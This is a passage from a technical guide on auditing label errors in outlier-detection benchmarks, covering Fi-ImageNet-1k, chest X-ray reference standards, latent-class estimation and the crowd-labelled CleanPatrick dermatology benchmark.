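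| ReImageNet's mark | Images | OOD | Shows an ImageNet object | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Even among the images that the first annotators had confidently marked as showing no ImageNet class, fewer than half proved to be OOD. Different instructions may explain some of the disagreement, since ReImageNet's annotators ignored inconspicuous objects and Fi-ImageNet-1k's did not. Still, moving all 2,597 images to the outlier set would have corrected the labels of 655 hidden outliers but added at least 962 false ones.

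The 655 confirmed hidden outliers are 1.3% of the validation set and barely affect an ordinary OOD benchmark. If a detector accepts 65% of them, the usual cutoff accepts about 95.4% of the true ID images instead of 95%. The false outliers in Species and Places distort the results far more, because they make up over half of the OOD images.

### Scores on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Detectors do badly on these images. Rozumnyi and colleagues give several "best" false-positive rates, which refer to different sets of detectors.

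| Detectors compared | Best combination | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers with 21 detection methods | DINOv3-7B with relative Mahalanobis++ | 64.4% |
| The classifier EVA02-L alone, with the same methods | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |
| Vision-language models given only ImageNet's class names | SigLIP2-g and SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8% |
| Vision-language models also given names of other things | SigLIP2-g with names from a dictionary and GPT-5.4 | 51.2% |

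The lowest rate for any usable detector is therefore 51.2%, and the lowest for an image classifier is 64.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 51.3%, the result for SigLIP2-g with GPT-5.4's names alone. Neither this 0.1-point difference nor the one between 64.4% and 65.0% is meaningful, because the standard error with 655 images is nearly two points.

The best-performing method gives the model a list of things that are not in ImageNet, and rejects a picture that matches those names better than ImageNet's. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the 522 things in the test set, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. A real user wouldn't have those names, but the result shows the model can tell most of the images apart when it is given the right names.

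EVA02-L's 65.0% is almost four times its 16.9% on NINCO. Somebody had already mistaken every picture in Fi-ImageNet-1k for a member of an ImageNet class, and over half the pictures show a close relative of that class, such as a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Because these are the outliers most likely to fool a labeller, they are a hard test, and the 65.0% is a poor guide to how often a detector will miss ordinary outliers.

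### How cleaning can change the comparison

Choosing or cleaning images with a model's help can also favour some detectors over others. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of pictures selected because a ResNet-50 classifier had confidently assigned them to a wrong class. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that ImageNet-O was the second hardest of the eleven older test sets for ResNet-50, but between fifth and seventh hardest for the other seven classifiers. The selection seems to have made the test unusually hard for networks like the one used to select the images.

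Using a model to clean a test set can bias the benchmark in that model's favour. Suppose an OOD set contains 100 pictures with an ImageNet object in the background. Two equally good networks each recognise 60 of the objects, including 40 that both recognise, so each starts with 60 false positives caused by wrong labels. If reviewers see the first network's predictions and remove only the 60 pictures in which it recognised an object, the first network has none of these false positives left, while the second still has 20.

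NINCO was built using a Vision Transformer in this way, and the best detector on NINCO is also built on one. If this had given Vision Transformers a large advantage, it should have shown up most clearly in detectors that use class predictions, since the reviewers saw those predictions. With the plain confidence method, the leading Vision Transformer had an average FPR95 of 51.9%, worse than the 47.2% of ConvNeXt-B, a network of a different design. Any bias is therefore probably small, and reviewers who found further objects on their own would have reduced it.

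The best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k gives more reason for concern. GPT-5.4 wrote the list of names that lowered FPR95 to about 51%, and it also described the pictures for the annotators, who admitted a picture only if they could name what it showed. If annotators found it easier to name things that GPT-5.4 had described well, the test set may contain too many things from GPT-5.4's list. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead attribute the result to having asked GPT-5.4 for things easily confused with each ImageNet class, which are what this test set contains. Both explanations fit the finding that GPT-5.4's names beat the dictionary's here but did worse on average on thirteen other test sets.

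Suggestions from a model can also lead reviewers to the wrong label. In the ImageNet audit by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers accepted the model's label for 24.7% of the flagged images, while experts accepted it for 17.7% of them. The experts more often decided that neither label was right. For example, a picture of a camel spider was labeled "tick", the model suggested "scorpion", and the workers agreed with the model. The workers also knew less and spent five seconds on each image, while the experts spent 67, so the model's suggestion wasn't the only reason for the difference.

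Excluding ambiguous images can affect results even more. Fi-ImageNet-1k excludes 980, more than it keeps. If all 980 were OOD, the best classifier's FPR95 could be anywhere from 26% to 86%, depending on how many it accepted as in-distribution. The 64.4% FPR95 therefore applies only to outliers that people could identify with confidence. Publishing the ambiguous images as a separate group would let others measure the effect of excluding them.

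The errors are still worth correcting, and models can help. When Volkov and colleagues reviewed difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators, the annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's label in about half the cases. An auditor can keep most of this benefit by asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see any prediction, then letting them revise it and saving both versions. A small set that experts labelled separately also helps. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, whose annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions, includes a check of this kind on animals of the weasel family. If a detector leads on the revised labels but not on the first judgements or the experts' labels, the lead may come from the influence of the model that helped with the cleaning.

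## Checking diagnoses used as ground truth

Medical images are harder to label than everyday photographs. Few people can recognize pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and even a radiologist may need the patient's history to be sure. Medical benchmarks therefore depend on a reference standard, the procedure whose result researchers treat as the true diagnosis. Different procedures produce different errors, so an auditor should first find out which one was used for the labels.

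### Where the diagnoses come from

The largest chest X-ray collections take their labels from radiology reports, which a program searches for the names of diseases. Such programs often label a disease as present when the radiologist had ruled it out. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" although the radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

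Other labels come from a single reader. For MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands, a Stanford radiologist marked each study normal or abnormal while writing the usual report. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner (2019) relabelled 714 of these studies without seeing the original labels. MURA had labelled as abnormal 92% of the studies in which he found fractures, but only 60% of those in which he found worn joints. The Stanford team suggested that many of its radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The team had reviewed 100 studies labelled abnormal and found worn joints in 35, which gave the impression that the labels covered this condition. It would also have had to review studies labelled normal to find out how many cases were missing.

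A panel corrects some of its individual readers' mistakes, but it often works from the images alone. A biopsy gives much stronger evidence of disease, but it rarely confirms that somebody is healthy, because doctors mostly biopsy patients who already look ill. Researchers can also wait to see who develops symptoms, which takes time and can't always show whether the disease was present at the time of the scan.

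| Source of the label | Typical hidden outlier | Typical false outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Program that searches reports | a disease the radiologist didn't mention | a disease the radiologist ruled out |
| One reader | a faint fracture the reader overlooked | a harmless variation the reader took for disease |
| Panel that sees only images | a disease that doesn't show in the image | a shadow that the patient's history would explain |
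| Biopsy | a tumour that the needle missed | borderline cells that the pathologist misjudged |
| Follow-up | a patient who went to another hospital | a disease that began after the scan |

### "No finding" does not mean healthy

The clean class of a medical benchmark often consists of images whose reports mention no disease, and one-class detectors may train on such images too. But radiologists write reports for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and Oakden-Rayner points out that they omit findings this doctor already knows about or doesn't need. A report may say only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, even if that X-ray showed a serious disease, so a program that read every report perfectly would still label some sick patients clean.

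Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared labels from reports with labels from images for 500 X-ray studies in CheXpert, a Stanford collection. One radiologist labelled the summary section of each report without seeing the images. Five others labelled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote decided each label. The report label was "no finding" for 64 studies, but the panel saw a finding in 40 of them. Among the other 436 studies, the panel saw nothing wrong in 38.

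If the panel was right, 62.5% of the studies labelled clean were outliers and 8.7% of those labelled outliers were clean. The AUROC formula then gives a perfect detector an expected score of only 0.64, provided that the mislabelled studies are typical of their true class.

Enlarged hearts caused many of the disagreements. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 101 studies where the report label was negative. Radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed, since they X-ray the same patients repeatedly. In some reports, the enlarged heart appeared in the detailed findings but not in the summary, the only part the labelling radiologist had.

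Other reviews found fewer hidden outliers. The two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study accepted between 75% and 85% of the "no finding" labels they checked. They could see each label when asked whether they agreed with it, which makes a finding easier to overlook. The study also used only X-rays taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing, so its sample probably included fewer very ill people. The error rate from one hospital ward or one set of instructions may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

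### Reviewing the disease labels

Oakden-Rayner also looked at 50 images from each class of ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A permissive rule counted a label as right if the image could plausibly show the finding, while a stricter rule was closer to how radiologists normally report. The last column gives the estimate published by the collection's makers, who had tested their text-mining program on reports from a different dataset.

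| Label | Right, permissive rule | Right, stricter rule | Makers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |

With 50 images per class, the sampling error is up to about 14 percentage points, which is too small to explain the largest gaps. The program may have processed the reports accurately, but its developers' figures don't measure how accurately the reports describe the images.

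The emphysema labels were mostly wrong because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images, it referred to air trapped under the skin, not to the lung disease. The labels for collapsed lungs were mostly right, but 80% of those images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Often the drain was the only sign of it. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. A detector could do well on this class by finding drains and still miss untreated patients, who most need attention.

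Anyone repeating such a review should count patients as well as images. In ChestX-ray14, 43% of the patients have more than one X-ray, and these patients account for 84% of the images. About a tenth of the images come from 151 people. If a radiologist never mentions one patient's long-standing disease, the same error can recur in dozens of nearly identical images.

Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists each checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. Each set of 120 had 20 images from each of six classes. The table shows the share of labels each radiologist accepted.

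| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

The lung cancer labels did worst overall. The radiologists rejected them in 57 of 80 readings, and Rafferty and Rajan report 18 changes to "no finding" and 13 to infection or fluid. Some of the rejections may have occurred because Rafferty and Rajan, on a radiologist's advice, treated the broader original label, "lung lesion", as lung cancer. That can't explain the 18 changes to "no finding", since an image with a visible lesion would still have a finding.

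Averaged across all six classes with equal weight, the radiologists accepted only 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. But "no finding" is by far the largest class and has some of the best labels, so weighting the classes by their size in the study's version of MIMIC-CXR raises agreement to about 69% and 73%. That is still poor, but the unweighted figures would badly overstate the collection's overall error rate.

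At least one radiologist rejected the label of 70 CheXpert images. The original report supported the radiologist in 64 of these cases, so the labelling program was the main source of these errors. The two radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the disease label and the other saw no disease or couldn't tell.

### Two references for the same patients

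Better text mining would not make report labels and image labels interchangeable. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label the X-rays and reports of 650 patients in Cambridge by hand. The radiologists labelled the X-rays without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior colleague settled their disagreements about the X-rays.

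Across 12 conditions, the image labels contained 794 positive findings, 59% of which were negative in the reports. The reports contained 618 positive findings, 40% of which were negative in the image labels. The direction of the disagreement depended on the condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, 75% of the cases that image readers saw were not positive in the reports. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, 63% of the reported cases were not positive in the image labels.

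Many of these disagreements reflect different information rather than mistakes. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever may call a white patch consolidation, while one who sees only the image may call it an opacity, a broader term for any whitened area. Fytas and colleagues therefore don't declare either reference correct. Image labels are better for testing whether a detector finds what is visible, and report labels for testing whether it agrees with the doctors' interpretation. Benchmark designers should state which of these they mean in their written definition of an outlier.

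The choice of labels affected both scores and rankings. For consolidation, the models' mean AUROC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels, although most of the models had learned from reports. The model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. For atelectasis, the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. Rankings barely changed for fluid around the lung, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history.

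Some of the changes in rank are between models with similar scores, so a model can fall several places without losing much accuracy. Still, a hospital that picked the top model for consolidation would have picked a different one depending on the reference.

Fytas and colleagues also had 735 MIMIC-CXR cases labelled, this time with separate labels for the detailed findings and the summary of each report. The labels from the two sections often differed and led to different model rankings. Benchmark makers who describe their labels as "report-based" should therefore also name the section they used.

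### A perfect detector and an imperfect reference

Even a fairly accurate reference can make an excellent detector look mediocre. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the reference labels 90% of the ill patients as ill (its sensitivity) and 95% of the healthy patients as healthy (its specificity). In the P@N formula, β is then 0.10 and α is 0.05.

| | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy | Total |
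|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly ill** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Truly healthy** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 patients labelled ill, 45 are healthy, so only 67% of the positive labels are right. A perfect detector that flags exactly the 100 ill patients finds 90 of the 135 and appears to miss a third of the cases. Its precision appears to be 90%, because ten of the patients it flags are labelled healthy.

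With N set to 135, the 35 extra places add about two false outliers, so the expected P@N is 92/135, or 0.68. The expected AUROC is 0.83. As in the earlier example with rare outliers, the false outliers cause most of the damage.

### Random errors and shared errors

Adding readers improves the reference diagnosis only if they make different mistakes. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) distinguishes classification noise, which varies randomly between readings, from reference bias, which misclassifies the same kinds of patient every time. Disagreement between repeated readings reveals the noise but not the bias, since independent readers can all make the same mistake.

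Suppose three readers, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, make their errors independently. The majority is wrong about an ill patient only when at least two readers miss the disease:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028

The panel therefore misses about three of the 100 ill patients instead of ten, and labels only about seven of the 900 healthy patients as ill instead of 45. The perfect detector's expected P@N rises from 0.68 to 0.94. If the three readers always make the same mistakes, however, the score stays at 0.68.

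Real panels are likely to fall between these extremes. Oakden-Rayner often couldn't see anything behind the heart in ChestX-ray14 images because the conversion to smaller files had turned the heart pure white. Suppose six of the 100 ill patients have disease hidden this way, and each reader misses four others at random. A majority vote of three readers misses about 6.5 patients on average, and even a much larger panel would still be expected to miss at least six. Finding those six requires other evidence, such as the original image file or a CT scan.

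Readers can also share errors because they rely on the same faulty laboratory test or see each other's diagnoses. McHugh and colleagues warn that seeing earlier diagnoses pulls later opinions towards them. Hiding earlier diagnoses prevents this, but it can't help with disease that none of the readers could have seen.

McHugh and colleagues' main evidence on random error comes from a trial of a blood test for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Three outside experts reviewed each of 447 patients. The test's AUROC was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom the experts and the treating hospital all agreed, and 0.818 when every patient received a forced diagnosis. McHugh and colleagues estimated the panel's error rate from the experts' disagreements and introduced random errors at that rate into the labels of the 290 patients. This lowered the AUROC to 0.815, close to the 0.818 observed with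 forced diagnoses.

The match fits their explanation that noisy diagnoses hid the test's true performance. But patients on whom four sources agree are probably also easier to diagnose, so the test may have done worse on the others. To address this, McHugh and colleagues looked at patients with pneumonia or similar infections, who were especially hard to classify. Among those on whom the experts agreed, the AUROC was 0.87, about the same as for the 290. However, this group included very few patients without sepsis, and the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 1.00. Some of the researchers also worked for Immunexpress, which makes the test.

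A detector can learn an error from its training labels that testing misses because the test labels contain the same error, as in the earlier example of scratches labelled clean in both the training and test sets. Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, trained a program to draw boxes around hardened plaque on dental X-rays. With accurate labels, its average precision was 0.77. When the training boxes had twice the correct area, average precision fell to 0.24 on accurate test labels, but it did not drop significantly when the test boxes were also twice the correct area.

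The size of the fall is partly due to the scoring rule. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered, so a box with twice the area of the true one always counted as wrong, even if it contained the true box completely.

### Estimating errors without a perfect reference

If no reference is perfect, two imperfect ones can sometimes reveal each other's error rates. Statisticians call this latent-class estimation, because the true class of each patient, ill or healthy, is latent, or unobserved. Hui and Walter introduced the best-known version in 1980. It uses two tests on patients from two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method, lists its assumptions:

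- The populations have different disease rates.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The tests are conditionally independent, so once a patient's true state is known, the result of one test gives no further information about the other.

There are six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the disease rate in each population. Every patient has one of four results: positive on both tests, positive on only the first, positive on only the second, or negative on both. The four shares must add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and the two populations together supply six. The expected share of patients who are positive on both tests, for example, is

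Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the disease rate. The first part counts ill patients whom both tests detect, and the second counts healthy patients whom both tests mislabel.

Suppose the two tests are radiologists, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They read X-rays of 2,000 patients at each of two hospitals, where 20% and 40% of patients are ill. The next table gives the expected counts if their errors are independent and if they share some misses. In either case, each radiologist misses ten of every 100 ill patients, but the two miss only one patient in common if their errors are independent and six if they share misses.

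| Errors | Disease rate | Both positive | One positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 328 | 224 | 1,448 |
| Independent | 40% | 651 | 258 | 1,091 |
| Shared misses | 20% | 348 | 184 | 1,468 |
| Shared misses | 40% | 691 | 178 | 1,131 |

From the independent counts, the method recovers all six true values. (Swapping "ill" and "healthy" gives a second solution, which can be ruled out if the radiologists do better than chance.) From the counts with shared misses, it estimates each radiologist's sensitivity at 96% instead of 90%, and the disease rates at 18.7% and 37.4%. These estimates are wrong because the method effectively treats some of the patients whom both radiologists missed as healthy. They still reproduce the counts exactly, so a researcher can't detect the problem by checking how well the model fits.

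Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that severe disease is often easier for all tests to detect, so different tests tend to miss the same mild cases. Another infection can also make several tests falsely positive in the same person without the disease. In simulations with five tests and 500 patients, ignoring these shared errors biased the estimates. Treating one imperfect test as the truth also biased the estimates in every scenario tested.

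Keddie and colleagues recommend a model in which each patient has an unobserved value, such as severity, that affects all the related tests. They advise using it even when it is unclear whether the tests are related, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. But two tests in two populations provide only six numbers, all of which are needed to estimate six other unknowns, so the relationship between the tests can't be estimated too. That requires more tests, preferably of different kinds. Their simulations used five tests, of which four resembled blood tests for antibodies and the fifth resembled a laboratory culture, with errors independent of the other four.

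The assumption of equal accuracy in both populations can also fail. A hospital with more illness may have more severe cases, which radiologists detect more easily. The estimates also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on planning a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, calculates that 50,000 samples would determine a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

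For an outlier benchmark, the method would estimate α and β, which could then be used in the P@N correction. A detector trained on the reference's labels would be a poor choice for the second test because it may have learned the reference's mistakes, and the method would then underestimate how often both are wrong.

### Using agreement to settle disputed labels

Gutierrez and Papa (2026), in *Ensemble-based label adjudication (EBLA)*, go further and use two imperfect methods to relabel individual cases. They accept the label wherever the two methods agree, train five different classifiers on those cases, and let the classifiers vote on the rest. If each method is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other, the expected error rate among the agreed labels is

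ε² / ((1 − ε)² + ε²)

For ε = 15%, this is 3.0%. In a test on 569 breast samples with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists, Gutierrez and Papa made two copies of the labels and flipped 15% of each at random. Their method raised the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 97%. Because they flipped the labels in each copy separately, the errors in the two copies were independent, so the test didn't measure how the method performs when they aren't.

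The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each method is still wrong 15% of the time, but the methods are wrong about some of the same patients.

| Share of each method's errors made by both | Cases on which the methods agree | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent) | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 85% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 15% |

As the methods share more errors, they agree more often, but the labels they agree on become less accurate. The classifiers learn from those labels without checking them. Using five different kinds of classifier doesn't solve this, because all five train on the same mistakes.

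Gutierrez and Papa applied the method to breathlessness in 45 patients on ventilators who couldn't communicate. An observer's rating and a measure of breathing effort agreed on 81% of 281 paired observations. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the agreed labels are wrong. If the methods erred independently, each about 11% of the time, they would agree this often and 1.4% of the agreed labels would be wrong. They would also agree this often if each erred 15% of the time and they shared about a third of their errors, but then 6.7% of the agreed labels would be wrong. Gutierrez and Papa mention that deep sedation can reduce both breathing effort and visible distress, which is a likely cause of shared errors.

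After the classifiers voted, the apparent accuracy of the breathing measure rose from 81% to 86%. This is weak evidence for the new labels, because the procedure can't lower that figure. It doesn't change the agreed cases, and each disputed case either remains an error for the breathing measure or becomes a success. Settling the 54 disputed cases by coin toss would have raised the apparent accuracy to about 90% on average.

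Gutierrez and Papa present the method as a way to explore how large an effect errors in the reference could have, not as a replacement for the original analysis. Testing the independence assumption directly would require a better reference for a random sample of the agreed cases, which for X-rays could be a CT scan taken on the same day. If the scans showed disease in many patients whom both methods had labeled healthy, the agreed labels would be unsafe to use as the clean class.

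## Collecting and combining new judgements

Once auditors have chosen which items to recheck, they need people to judge them and a rule for turning conflicting answers into one label. CleanPatrick, a benchmark for programs that search image collections for errors, is a good worked example because its makers released every vote. According to the project's web page, *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits*, they built it because there was no common basis for comparing such programs.

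The images come from Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. Groh (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, describes taking 12,672 of them from one online atlas and 3,905 from another, along with the atlases' diagnoses.

### The questions

CleanPatrick's makers asked about three problems, each with a yes-or-no question. Two of them matter for outlier detection.

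An image is off-topic if it doesn't belong in a collection of skin conditions. Off-topic images include diagrams, pictures of laboratory equipment, and photographs of skin that are too blurred or too close up to help with diagnosis. These images are hidden outliers in a collection that is supposed to contain only skin conditions.

For wrong diagnoses, workers saw an image with its diagnosis and answered the question "is the label of this picture clearly wrong?" They had instructions to answer no if the diagnosis was unlikely but possible in special circumstances. A wrong diagnosis becomes an outlier error only if somebody uses the diagnoses to build an outlier benchmark. If melanomas are the outliers, for instance, a mislabelled melanoma is a hidden outlier.

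(The third question asked whether two images were near duplicates, such as a photograph and its thumbnail.)

The workers were volunteers on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images and win prizes of roughly $0.50 to $20 for accuracy on cases with known answers. In total, 933 workers cast 496,377 votes, an average of ten per item for each question. Individual workers cast between 1 and 15,630 votes.

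### From votes to a probability

Majority voting counts every worker equally, which is a poor fit for a crowd that may include both medical experts and people clicking at random. CleanPatrick's makers instead adapted a 2009 model called GLAD, which estimates how good each worker is and how difficult each item is:

chance that a worker answers "yes" = σ(worker's ability × item's parameter), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

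The item's parameter is positive if the right answer is yes and negative if it is no. The closer it is to zero, the harder the item. A worker with ability 2 says yes to an item with parameter 1 with probability σ(2), or 88%, and to an item with parameter 0.1 with probability 55%. A worker with ability 0 is guessing, and one with negative ability is wrong more often than right.

Suppose each item's parameter is equally likely beforehand to be +1 or −1, and five workers, A to E, have known abilities that make them right 90%, 80%, 60%, 60% and 20% of the time. The log-odds of "yes" are then the sum of the abilities of the workers who said yes, minus the sum of the abilities of those who said no.

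| Image | A (2.2) | B (1.4) | C (0.4) | D (0.4) | E (−1.4) | Majority | Model's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.35 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.55 |

For image 1, the sum is 2.2 + 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 1.4 = 4.2, and σ(4.2) is 0.99. The two best workers outvote the other three, and E's "no" counts in favour of "yes" because E is usually wrong.

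In practice the abilities are unknown, so the model estimates them and the item parameters from the votes. It then draws 1,000 plausible values of each item's parameter and takes the share above zero as the probability of "yes".

This approach has some weaknesses. Reversing the sign of every ability and item parameter would explain the votes equally well, so CleanPatrick has to assume that most workers are not adversarial. More seriously, the model assigns high ability to workers who agree with others. If most of the crowd mistakes an unusual form of a disease for a wrong diagnosis, the model will give the most weight to the people who make that mistake consistently. It also has no separate term for a worker's general tendency to say yes, so it can't distinguish a careless worker from a careful one who is very reluctant to call a label wrong.

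### Expert review and the cutoff

CleanPatrick then asked three dermatologists, each with more than five years of experience, to check a sample. For each of the three questions, it divided the items into 20 bins by the model's probability and drew 20 at random from each bin, which gave 400 items per question. The dermatologists followed the same instructions as the crowd, and their majority vote decided each answer.

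The makers used these answers to set a separate cutoff for each question. Each cutoff is the average probability in the bin where the share of expert "yes" answers begins to rise. Image 3 in the table above would pass a cutoff of 0.5 but not the cutoffs this rule produced.

| | Off-topic image | Clearly wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Images above the cutoff | 613 (4%) | 5,346 (32%) |
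| Agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | about 0.60 | about 0.42 |
| Checked items on which experts and crowd match | 96% | 67% |

A cutoff of 0.77 is less strict than it sounds. The rule only requires experts' "yes" answers to start becoming more common there, so experts may still disagree with most of the labels above it.

### Reading the agreement figures

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much better raters agree than they would by chance:

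alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.667 as unreliable. CleanPatrick also computes Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters at a time.

Alpha is useful here because raw agreement is misleading when outliers are rare. Suppose two experts check 100 images and each calls five off-topic, with three in common. They agree on 96 images. Two people who each said yes at random 5% of the time would disagree on about 9.5% of images, so alpha is 1 − 4/9.5, or 0.58. If each expert had called half the images off-topic and they still disagreed on four, alpha would be 0.92.

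The off-topic figures look much like the first case. The alpha of 0.60 reflects disagreement over a few unusual images, and its 95% interval is wide, from 0.20 to 0.85. The 96% match between experts and crowd is also weaker evidence than it seems, because so few images are off-topic. In a random sample where 4% are, someone who always answered no would also be right about 96% of the time. The off-topic labels are probably still good, since most people can recognise a diagram, but 400 checks with few positive cases can't firmly establish this.

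### Can the wrong-diagnosis labels serve as ground truth?

The second set of labels has a bigger problem. CleanPatrick says its cautious question makes high agreement possible, but the three experts reached an alpha of only about 0.42. They also found far fewer errors than the crowd. A majority of them judged only 33 of the 400 diagnoses they checked (8%) clearly wrong, while the benchmark labels 32% of all diagnoses as wrong.

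Someone who answered no for all 400 images would have matched the experts on 367, or 92%. The crowd matched them on 67%, so it disagreed with them about 132 images. Even if the crowd caught all 33 errors the experts found, it must also have flagged 132 other images. The experts would agree with at most 33 of its 165 flags, or one in five. This assumes that the 67% refers to the final labels and the same 400 images.

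In that most favourable case, a detector that ranked the experts' 33 errors first and the rest at random would have an expected AUROC of only 0.60 against the crowd's labels, so a low AUROC on this task is partly a result of the labels.

The experts aren't a perfect reference either. They often disagreed with each other, and a photograph may not show the evidence behind the original diagnosis. But there is no obvious reason to think the crowd's labels are closer to the truth than the experts' labels.

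CleanPatrick's makers anticipated doubts about the experts' disagreement and tested whether it affects the ranking of detectors:

- They removed each expert in turn and rescored four detectors on the 400 images. SelfClean, the group's own program, came first every time, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.60, and the other three kept the same order.
- They resampled both the experts and the images 1,000 times. SelfClean had the highest average AUROC, 0.56.
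- They recalculated the cutoff with resampled experts. It ranged from about 0.51 to 0.77, which changed the number of wrong diagnoses from roughly 5,300 to 6,500. They report that the ranking of detectors didn't change.
- They dropped images with few votes. The ranking held for every minimum up to ten votes.

This is reasonable evidence that SelfClean is the best of the four on this task, though not by a clear margin. In the resampling, its 95% interval was 0.44 to 0.67, and the interval for Confident Learning, the next best detector, was 0.42 to 0.62. Both intervals include 0.5, the value for a random ranking.

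The order below first place is less stable than the makers suggest. On the crowd's labels, Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while BHN, another method for finding wrong labels, had about 0.55. On the experts' labels, Confident Learning scored 0.55 and BHN 0.51. With only 33 positive cases, the swap could be due to chance, but the checks still don't show that the two sets of labels produce the same ranking of detectors.

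The checks also don't test the number of wrong diagnoses, because each one keeps the rule that places the cutoff where expert "yes" answers begin to rise. Under that rule, the count never falls much below 5,300. An earlier table of CleanPatrick results gives a base rate of 22% for the same task instead of 32%. The labels are therefore best read as a record of which diagnoses looked clearly wrong to this crowd. Anyone who wants to correct Fitzpatrick17k, or use its diagnoses to define outliers, would need to recheck them.

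### How detectors did on the off-topic images

*Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) describes SelfClean, a detector that, unlike most, learns its features from the collection it is checking. SelfClean first trains a neural network on the images, without their labels, to give matching outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same image. It then joins the most similar images into clusters, and joins those into larger clusters until only one is left. Images that join late, alone or in small groups, rank as the most likely to be off-topic.

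CleanPatrick's comparison includes several classical detectors, which work on features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Isolation Forest splits the data at random values of random features and counts how many splits it takes to separate an image from the rest, since unusual images need fewer. HBOS builds a histogram for each feature and gives high scores to images that fall in sparse parts of the histograms. ECOD gives high scores to images that fall in the tails of the features' distributions.

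| Detector | P@100 | P@500 | P@1000 | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| ECOD | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| SelfClean | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

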